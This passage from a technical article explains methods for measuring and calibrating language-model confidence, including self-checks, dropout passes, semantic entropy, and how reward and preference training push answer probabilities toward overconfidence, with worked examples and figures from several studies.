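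Sampling settings also affect the average. Llama 3.1 8B had a much lower full-text score on GSMHard, about 0.67, but Ma and colleagues generated its responses at a temperature of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the smaller Llama model. A higher temperature selects improbable tokens more often, so some of the larger model's advantage in ECE may come from this setting rather than a better ability to detect its mistakes.

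Long reasoning dilutes the evidence of a mistake, as padding does. If the pencil response had 250 tokens instead of 25, the geometric mean of its token probabilities would be 0.98 with the mistake and 0.99 without it. Looking for the stretch of text with the lowest confidence avoids some of this dilution, but like the minimum token probability, it is biased against longer texts.

In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) measured that bias in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 16 times. Mallappa scored the answers with an existing method that averages how concentrated the model's predictions are over windows of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average. He calculated AUROC by comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem.

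| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter responses first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window average, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Shorter responses were more often correct, and the window score mostly tracked length. Without the information from length, it did no better than guessing, and the average over the whole response behaved the same way. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems and 96 of the GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers, so the estimates are rough. Mallappa also notes that the method's developers reported gains with much larger models and harder problems. Ma and colleagues tested scores based on the probabilities of the written tokens and compared answers to different questions, so differences in difficulty can improve the results.

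### Asking the model again

A second question can make the model judge its answer. Ma and colleagues used a method from Kadavath and colleagues in which the model sees the question and its own response and says whether the response is true or false. The confidence score is

$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}.$$

On GSMHard, this lowered the ECE from 0.622 to 0.333 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.725 to 0.251 for Llama 3.2 3B. The ECE barely fell for the other models, from 0.637 to 0.634 for the distilled DeepSeek model and from 0.190 to 0.183 for Qwen3 8B. Those two models apparently assigned almost as much probability to their verdicts as to their answers.

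Normally the model has to process the question and response again before answering the true-or-false question. Ma and colleagues also tried adding the true-or-false question directly after the original response, which reduced the number of tokens to process by 88 percent on average. The ECE was as good or better in 10 of 15 tests, but much worse for the two Llama models on GSMHard, at 0.465 and 0.481.

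### Repeated passes with dropout

Their other alternative uses dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network. The model first writes its response normally. The researchers then keep that text fixed and run the model over it several times with dropout on, recording its probabilities for each answer token. With $P_t$ for the probabilities in pass $t$ and $H$ for entropy, the disagreement over $T$ passes is

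$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_t).$$

The confidence score is one minus this disagreement, with a minimum of zero, averaged over the answer tokens. Suppose half the passes give "33" a probability of 1 and the other half give "31" a probability of 1. Each pass has an entropy of zero, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, so the score is 0.31. The method can therefore detect uncertainty even when every pass gives one answer a probability of 1. In the experiments, the disagreement levelled off after about five passes.

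Dropout gave the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the Brier score from assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

| Model | ECE, true or false | ECE, dropout | Brier, dropout | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.333 | 0.152 | 0.252 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.251 | 0.078 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
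| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 0.634 | 0.102 | 0.239 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 0.183 | 0.028 | 0.148 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.285 | 0.188 | 0.248 | 0.210 |

Dropout had a better Brier score than the constant only for Qwen3 8B. Much of dropout's gain in ECE probably comes from lowering the scores in general. The researchers chose the dropout rate for each model and dataset using 100 labelled examples, and the choice mattered a lot. For Llama 3.1 8B, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.20 reduced ECE from 0.308 to 0.141 on the GSMHard examples but increased it from 0.159 to 0.576 on the GSM8K examples. More dropout tends to create more disagreement and lower scores, which helps when most answers are wrong. Choosing the rate with labelled examples is therefore a rough form of recalibration, which a later section covers.

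### Why rewards have few uncertain answers to work with

Reinforcement learning samples several outputs, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If some samples had more suitable answer-token probabilities than others, a reward could favour those samples, and training might then correct the probabilities.

Yaldiz and colleagues looked for such samples before training their Qwen3 models. For each question, they generated 64 outputs with reasoning and recorded the probability of the token that states the decision. The table shows the share of outputs in which this probability was above 0.99.

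| Task | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 97.6% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Safe or unsafe messages | 99.8% | 94.6% | 97.2% |

Of the 64 outputs for each question, an average of between 0.1 and 3.4 had an answer probability of 0.99 or less. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that rewards can't produce calibrated answers here, because there are no calibrated samples to reinforce.

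When answer probabilities are close to one, a calibration reward based on the Brier score is nearly the same as a reward for being correct. A wrong answer has a penalty of 0.980 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.998 at 0.999, while a right answer has a penalty of almost zero at either. The study did not train a model with such a reward. Training might still improve calibration, because a few samples are uncertain, but progress would probably be slow.

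Their solution is to train the decision token directly. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if the output was correct, and an equal probability for every option if it was wrong. On commonsense questions, Qwen3 1.7B had an ECE of 16.0 percent after this training, compared with 24.4 percent after training with rewards alone, at the same accuracy.

Even perfect training on these targets would leave some overconfidence. If the model's reasoning leads to the right option with probability $q$ and there are $K$ options, the average target for the chosen option is

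$$q + \frac{1-q}{K}.$$

With two options and reasoning that is right 80 percent of the time, the target for the chosen option is 0.9. Yaldiz and colleagues set the targets this high so that the chosen option would remain the most probable one. A lower target could make the model state a different answer from the one its reasoning supports.

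## Does adding up answers with the same meaning give calibrated confidence?

A score based on a single response depends on what that response says before the answer. Sampling many responses to the same question reduces this problem, because each sample has its own text before the answer. One can then group the samples by meaning. The semantic confidence is the share of samples in the largest group. It is well calibrated for base models that answer directly, even though they train only on tokens, but often badly calibrated for assistants and for models that reason before answering.

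### One meaning in several wordings

Suppose a model gives these probabilities to its answers to "What is the capital of France?"

| Answer | Probability of the string | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| "Lyon" | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The top string has a sequence probability of 0.40. Read as a confidence score, that would mean the answer is probably wrong, yet the model answers Paris 85 percent of the time. The probability of a meaning $m$ is the sum over all the strings that express it:

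$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ means } m} P(y \mid x).$$

The split can change which answer ranks first. If "Lyon" had a probability of 0.35 and the three Paris wordings had 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, the most probable string would be wrong, although 65 percent of samples would be right.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but "Bathtub", a more common way to express the idea, takes probability from it despite not being an option. They also report that GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

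Their remedy divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:", which compensates for rare wordings. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5 to 63.3 percent on ARC Easy, another set. The ratio can help choose among listed options, but it isn't a confidence score because it can exceed one.

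### Several right answers with different meanings

Adding up the probabilities of different wordings works when a question has only one right answer. If someone asks for a city on the Rhône, a model might name Lyon, Avignon and Arles a third of the time each. Its semantic confidence is then 0.33, even though every answer is right. Summaries have the same problem, since two good summaries of an article can include different facts. Grouping by meaning correctly separates them, but the probability of the largest group is then a poor measure of quality.

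Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, measure confidence from the shape of the output distribution instead. They assume that a confident model gives its good outputs much more probability than the rest, however many good ones there are. Their ratio score is the probability of the best beam search candidate divided by that of the $k$-th best, with $k$ chosen on validation data. If four good summaries have a probability of 0.2 each and the tenth candidate has 0.002, the ratio for $k = 10$ is 100.

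Their other score, tail thinness, rescales the candidates' probabilities to sum to one and adds up their squares:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2.$$

This is 1 if one candidate has all the probability, 0.25 if four share it equally, and 0.01 if a hundred do. So it still penalises a model for having four good outputs, though much less than for spreading its probability over a hundred.

Flores and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, BART and Flan-T5, and generated 100 candidates for each input. They measured how well each score's ranking of the outputs matched a ranking by automatic quality measures. The table gives the size of the rank correlation on four of their nine datasets, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

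| Task | Model | Average token probability | Ratio | Tail thinness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | BART | 0.028 | 0.653 | 0.648 |
| | Flan-T5 | 0.370 | 0.209 | 0.190 |
| Russian–English translation | BART | 0.530 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| | Flan-T5 | 0.023 | 0.491 | 0.506 |
| News summaries (XSUM) | BART | 0.119 | 0.082 | 0.131 |
| | Flan-T5 | 0.078 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| News summaries (CNN) | BART | 0.109 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
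| | Flan-T5 | 0.156 | 0.055 | 0.031 |

The new scores helped a lot in three of the four translation tests but hardly at all with news summaries. Scores based on repeated passes with dropout did better on the summaries, where the best of these scores had correlations of 0.30 to 0.38. Flores and colleagues suspect that summaries need a $k$ above their limit of 100, which would add to the method's already heavy computation. You also can't identify a confident mistake from the shape. For example, Flan-T5 got high scores on some Filipino–English translations despite failing to translate key terms.

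The paper calls these correlations "calibration", but a ratio of 100 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being correct. A summary can also be partly good, so it isn't clear what its accuracy would be. The evidence on calibration in the strict sense comes from questions with one right answer.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned the grouping of answers into a practical method. They sample several answers and use a smaller language model to check each pair for entailment. Two answers count as equivalent if each implies the other in the context of the question. The semantic entropy is then

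$$-\sum_m P(m \mid x) \ln P(m \mid x).$$

In the Paris example, the entropy is 1.32 over strings and 0.42 over meanings, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about wording.

Kuhn and colleagues tested this on four OPT models, released in 2022, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. With ten samples per question, the largest model's answers had an average of 1.89 different meanings on trivia questions it answered correctly and 3.89 on those it got wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on these questions, compared with 0.79 for just counting the different meanings.

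They did not measure calibration, which they argued would require the total probability of every possible phrasing of the correct answer, an intractable calculation. Counting samples avoids this problem, because the share of samples with a given meaning estimates that meaning's total probability without a list of phrasings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a version of semantic entropy based only on such counts performed about as well as the original. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning.

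### Calibration over meanings

Entropy can rank questions by uncertainty, but it isn't a probability. In a 2026 ICLR paper, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple use the share of answers with the most common meaning as the confidence score and ask when that score is calibrated.

The paper defines a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question and an output and assigns the output to one of a finite number of classes. In the Paris example, it puts three strings in the class "Paris" and one in "Lyon". The theory allows any grouping, and a model may be calibrated for one grouping and not for another. In the simple case of multiple choice, each letter is a class. The semantic confidence is the probability of the most probable class, and the answer counts as correct if that class matches the reference answer.

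Their main theorem connects the calibration of this score to the log loss used in training. Take all questions on which the model has confidence $c$, and suppose the top class is right in a fraction $a$ of them. Now multiply the probability of every string in the top class by $e^t$ and rescale all probabilities to sum to one. The average log loss changes by

$$\Delta(t) = \ln\left(c\,e^{t} + 1 - c\right) - a\,t.$$

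The logarithm comes from the rescaling, which affects every string. The term $a\,t$ is the gain on questions whose reference answer is in the top class. The slope at $t = 0$ is $c - a$, so a slightly negative $t$ lowers the loss if the model is overconfident, and a slightly positive $t$ lowers it if the model is underconfident. Because the function is convex, only when $c = a$ does no change in $t$, small or large, lower the loss.

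In the theorem, $t$ can take a different value between −1 and 1 for each confidence level. A model is perfectly calibrated for $B$ if and only if no such reweighting lowers its expected loss.

Suppose the top answer is right for only 70 percent of the questions where its confidence is 0.85. The best reweighting multiplies the probability of the top class by 0.41 before rescaling. "Paris" falls from 0.40 to 0.33, the other two Paris wordings fall to 0.21 and 0.16, and "Lyon" rises to 0.30. The three Paris wordings now add up to 0.70, and the average loss falls by 0.072. The wordings keep their proportions, so the correction doesn't depend on phrasing. It also doesn't depend on which questions the model got wrong.

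### Predicting the answer before writing it

The theorem doesn't explain why training would produce a calibrated model. For training to do so, the reweighting must be easy to learn. This is harder because the reweighting applies to whole answers, while the model generates one token at a time.

Suppose the model writes "Lyon" only in the sentence "The capital is Lyon", so that "The" opens 35 percent of its answers: 20 percent that end in Paris and 15 percent that end in Lyon. To multiply the Paris class by 0.41, the model must multiply the opening "Paris" by 0.41 but the opening "The" by only 0.66, since just 57 percent of the answers that start with "The" end in Paris. In general, the new probability of a token is proportional to

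$$P(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix}) \times \left[1 + (e^{t} - 1)\,g\right],$$

where $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if the model writes this token. The right $t$ depends on the semantic confidence, which is the value of $g$ before the first token. The model therefore has to predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. It only needs to predict its own answers, not the correct one.

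The full argument has three steps, with different support for each.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no reweighting of the top class lowers its loss | Proved |
| Training a base model leaves no easily learned reweighting that would lower its loss | Conjectured; an earlier theorem supports a similar claim about families of networks |
| The reweighting is easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution of answers | Conjectured; proved only that a small added circuit can compute it from such predictions |

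The last row leaves a gap in the argument, because training may fail to find a calculation that a network could represent. The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect calibration on TruthfulQA, which has many popular misconceptions.

The theory still makes testable predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Calibration may fail when a model reasons first, because it can't predict beforehand what answer its reasoning will reach. It may also fail after training on something other than log loss.

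### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Prompts with five solved examples led the models to respond with a few words, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, written reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of the ECE that has no sharp bin edges.

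Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated on all four datasets, whether they answered in a few words or a full sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. By contrast, Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with model size.

Image classifiers trained with a similar loss are often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves.

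Many post-trained models were overconfident. One comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version further trained on preferences between answers. The preference-trained version was clearly the worst calibrated. The theory applies to fine-tuning on example answers because that still uses log loss, but the preference training used a different objective.

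Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on both mathematics datasets, although the same models were calibrated when they answered immediately. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems.

### Weak pluralities

The underconfidence arises because the most common answer can be right even when many samples disagree with it. Suppose a base model's reasoning reaches the correct answer 60 percent of the time, and its mistakes lead to eight different wrong answers, each 5 percent of the time. In 50 samples, about 30 will agree on the correct answer, and each wrong answer will appear two or three times. The most common answer is almost certain to be right, but the semantic confidence is 0.60. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was nearly always right but had only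 a weak plurality.

The answer-token probability may still be close to one in each of the 50 samples, since each answer agrees with the reasoning in its sample. The uncertainty appears only when one compares samples.

For such questions, multiplying the top class's weight by $e$ would raise its probability from 0.60 to 0.80 and lower the loss by 0.29. But to do this, the model would have to favour the right line of reasoning from the first token, before it has worked out which answer that reasoning will give.

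The score of 0.60 is too low for the most common answer but accurate for a single response drawn at random, which is right 60 percent of the time. With direct answers, the score can instead be accurate for the most common answer and too high for a random response. In the Paris example, suppose the model is calibrated and one of the two answers is always correct. The most common answer is then right 85 percent of the time, but a random response is right only 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 75 percent of the time. A system that reports semantic confidence should therefore return the most common answer, not a random response.

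To test the explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K. Each add-on had to predict the model's distribution of final answers from the question alone, even when the model normally reasoned before answering. Where the add-on predicted poorly, the model tended to be poorly calibrated too. This happened when models reasoned first, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. These results fit the theory, but they cover only 15 combinations of model and answer style, from one model family and one dataset, so some other effect of reasoning could explain most of the pattern. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are stronger evidence because they were miscalibrated without reasoning.

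These questions all have short final answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) leaves open whether the result extends to scientific questions with long answers that depend on several linked steps.

### The cost of sampling

Generating 50 samples takes roughly 50 times as much compute as generating one answer, which may be acceptable for answers of a few words but less so for long reasoning. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough to rank answers, but a calibrated score needs more precision. If the true share is 0.85, the standard error of the estimate is 0.05 with 50 samples and 0.11 with 10.

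Small samples also make the score too high on average, for the same reason that search favours overestimated outputs. If a model gives two answers equally often, the larger group will contain an average of 56 percent of the samples when there are 50, and 62 percent when there are ten. A perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident by 6 or 12 points on such questions.

A sampling temperature that ranks answers well can spoil the calibration. Kuhn and colleagues got their best ranking at a temperature of 0.5, but the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues covers the model's original probabilities, which means a temperature of 1. For one-token answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would turn probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 into 0.97 and 0.03.

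### Deciding which answers mean the same

This method depends on grouping the answers correctly. For mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues could mostly extract the final number and compare it directly. For factual questions, they used a language model to shorten each response to its core answer and judge whether two responses agreed. Grouping mistakes change the confidence score even though the answering model is the same. If the judge put "The capital is Paris" in a group of its own, the semantic confidence in the first example would fall from 0.85 to 0.65.

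Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that their entailment check was right 92.7 percent of the time on trivia questions and 95.5 percent on questions about a given text. Some of the remaining cases have no clear solution. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched, which the model sometimes answered with "1 October 1998" and sometimes with just "1998". Their entailment check counted these as different meanings, so the model seemed uncertain, though the distinction probably didn't matter for that question.

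Pairwise judgments can also be inconsistent. A judge might accept "1998" as equivalent to both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", even though the two dates contradict each other. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common rule that compares each answer, in order, with the first member of every existing group. Suppose that out of ten samples, four give only the year, three give the October date and three give the March date. If a year-only answer comes first, all ten join one group and the confidence is 1.0. If one of the dates comes first, the year-only answers join that date's group and its confidence is 0.7.

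### Errors the model makes consistently

If a model answered "Lyon" in all 50 samples, its semantic confidence would be 1.0. A perfectly calibrated model would always be right at that confidence, but real models are sometimes wrong, particularly on questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA. *Semantic Energy* (2025) found that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that kept the same meaning across samples were wrong.

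Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated with the same meaning in all 15 samples. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.88 when they varied between samples and 0.46 when they were consistent. The second figure is almost inevitable, since the researchers selected those errors for their lack of variation. They also found that larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones. Consistent errors may therefore make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes as models improve.

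Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that samples from GPT-4.1, a post-trained OpenAI model from 2025, often agreed on a wrong answer. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question. On difficult science questions with four options, at least 80 percent of the samples agreed in 77 percent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those. Treating agreement as a confidence score gave an ECE of 0.41. The participants hadn't recorded the exact model version, but Ding got the same ECE in a repeat with a known version and 48 questions. Part of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions, which has nothing to do with meaning.

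Reasoning can make wrong answers more likely to agree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On 500 mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model agreed rose from 0.38 without reasoning to 0.51 with it. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five datasets, and in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model repeatedly got wrong both with and without reasoning. Base models' weak pluralities depend on wrong answers being scattered, so the underconfidence of base models may not carry over to models trained to reason.

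Comparing answers from different models may expose some errors that one model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. But Ding found that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain, so agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is correct either.

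Yu and colleagues tried to change the model's errors through training. In addition to the usual reward for being correct, they rewarded correct answers for agreeing with the model's other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. For a Llama model, this lowered the average ECE over four question-answering datasets from 0.173 to 0.108, whereas training with the correctness reward alone raised it to 0.186. They calculated confidence as $e$ to the power of minus the semantic entropy, rather than as the share of the most common meaning. In the Paris example, this gives 0.66 instead of 0.85, so their ECE values can't be compared directly with those based on the share.

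## What does post-training do to the probabilities?

A base model's probabilities describe which text is likely to come next. Post-training often rewards the model for good answers rather than for predicting text. If the model earns a reward for each correct answer, it does best by always giving the answer most likely to be right. Its probabilities therefore come to describe which answer it will choose, and they can be close to one even when that answer is little better than a guess.

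### From predicting to choosing

Suppose many questions look the same to a model, and the right answer is A for 60 percent of them and B for the other 40 percent. By the log-loss argument, an ideal base model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. As with Wagner and Abend's biased coin, sampling from these probabilities gives the right answer 52 percent of the time, while always answering A is right 60 percent of the time.

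Now let each right answer earn a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, so that A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it was before this training. The penalty keeps the model's language from degenerating. With $\pi(y)$ for the new probability of answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the old one and $r(y)$ for the average reward, training maximises

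$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a derivation of the best solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

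$$\beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The sum in the second term is another divergence, which is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best probability for an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

With $\beta = 0.1$, A has a weight of 0.6 × e⁶ ≈ 242 and B has a weight of 0.4 × e⁴ ≈ 22. The trained model assigns A a probability of 242/264 ≈ 0.92.

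| Training | Probability of A | Sampled answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.60 | 52.0% |
| Reward, β = 1 | 0.65 | 52.9% |
| Reward, β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 58.3% |
| Reward, β = 0.05 | 0.99 | 59.8% |

The training worked, since the model now gives more right answers. But A is still right only 60 percent of the time, so anyone who reads 0.92 as a confidence score will be overconfident by 32 percentage points.

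In principle, the original information survives. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. In the example here, the odds of A over B went from 1.5 to about 11.1, and β times the change in the logarithm of the odds is 0.2, which equals the difference in average reward. This calculation requires the reference model's probabilities as well, and it holds only if training has reached its optimum.

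The formula also implies that an answer with zero probability under the reference model will still have zero probability after post-training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) therefore describes post-training as redistributing probability within what the model had already learned.

This kind of redistribution magnifies small differences. Suppose slightly rewording the question lowers the model's estimate of the chance that A is right from 0.60 to 0.45. The reference probability drops by the same 0.15, but the trained model's probability falls from 0.92 to 0.23. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found something similar in Llama 2 7B. They drew 12 answers to each trivia question and used the disagreement among them to predict errors. The AUROC was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat version. Spreading the 12 samples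 over six paraphrases of the question raised the chat version's AUROC to 0.836 but hardly changed the base model's, which was 0.881. The chat model was apparently more uncertain than its answers to any single wording suggested.

In many systems, the reward is a score from a separate model trained on human ratings, not a measure of correctness. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that such reward models tend to give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are right.

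### Example answers and preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning, a kind of post-training that doesn't use rewards, trains the model on example answers with the same log loss as pretraining. If A is the right answer in 60 percent of the examples, the loss is still lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

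$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is also a log loss, but for predicting which of two answers is preferred. If A wins 60 percent of the pairs, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals 0.6 for A over B. With β = 0.1, that requires multiplying the odds of A by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. If the odds start at 1.5, a probability of 0.6, they rise to about 86, a probability of 0.99. The model's predicted preference then matches the preference rate exactly, but its probability for A is 39 points too high. Even with β = 1, the probability of A would rise to 0.69.

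The loss also depends only on ratios, so it would stay the same if the probabilities of A and B both fell by half and the lost probability went to unrelated text. This difference in objectives fits the comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which the DPO version of Mistral 7B was much worse calibrated than the base and supervised versions.

### Before and after

The best-known evidence is a pair of reliability diagrams that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. They plot the probability of each of the letters A to D against how often that letter was right, on a subset of MMLU. The points for the base model lie close to the diagonal, where the two are equal, and those for the post-trained model are clearly further away. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a range of professional and school exams. But OpenAI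 gave few details of the training, so the diagrams can't show which part of it caused the change.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested later open models, using the assistant versions of the six base models from the earlier MMLU table. They tested each one with both the plain prompt they had used for the base models and the chat format normally used with assistants.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, assistant, plain prompt | ECE, assistant, chat format |
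|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised the ECE by 13 points on average, and the chat format added almost 3 more. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the chat format.

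Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these calibration errors as averages over all four options, but the largest ones look like errors for the chosen letter alone. In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.421 and an error rate of 0.419. An ECE for the chosen letter alone would nearly equal the error rate if the model gave almost every letter it chose a probability of one. Averaged over all four options, the same probabilities would give an ECE of about 0.21. If the figures cover only the chosen letter, the base models' calibration errors need no upward correction either.

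### One model trained three ways

Comparisons of released models can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same questions for 1,600 steps each. They used supervised fine-tuning for one, DPO for another, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning, for the third. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

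The table shows averages over seven test tasks. In four of them, the model picks a label, and the confidence score is the probability of that label divided by the total probability of all the allowed labels. The other three are open-ended: arithmetic word problems, and trivia questions with and without supporting documents. For these, Xie and colleagues took the score from a self-check instead of the answer's own probability. The self-check is like the true-or-false question Kadavath and colleagues used, but the model answers "Yes" or "No".

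| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Reward training appears to have improved calibration slightly, but mostly because the model made fewer mistakes at the same confidence, as in the training by Yaldiz and colleagues. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, GRPO raised accuracy from 84.4 to 87.7 percent and lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.120, while average confidence stayed at about 0.99.

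The self-check on trivia questions without documents shows the effect of the rewards more clearly. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by score into ten equal groups. The figures below are the share of right answers and the average score in the fourth to eighth groups.

| Group | Starting model | GRPO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% right, score 0.98 | 30% right, score 0.00 | 23% right, score 0.31 |
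| 5 | 45% right, score 1.00 | 44% right, score 0.01 | 44% right, score 0.46 |
| 6 | 59% right, score 1.00 | 67% right, score 0.96 | 64% right, score 0.64 |
| 7 | 74% right, score 1.00 | 79% right, score 1.00 | 81% right, score 0.78 |
| 8 | 82% right, score 1.00 | 89% right, score 1.00 | 91% right, score 0.86 |

The GRPO training also rewarded correct self-checks. Under this reward, "Yes" is the best verdict when the answer is more likely right than wrong, and "No" is best otherwise. The GRPO scores follow this rule almost exactly, jumping from 0.01 to 0.96 as accuracy passes 50 percent. The penalty for diverging from the reference model had a weight of only 0.001. At that weight, the formula for the optimum multiplies the odds of the better verdict by about 22,000 for an advantage of one percentage point.

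A score that jumps like this is hard to use. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when the self-check score falls below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions with a lookup rose from 25 to 31 percent for the starting model and from 2 to 84 percent for the supervised model. Only the supervised model lets someone choose how many lookups to run by adjusting the threshold.

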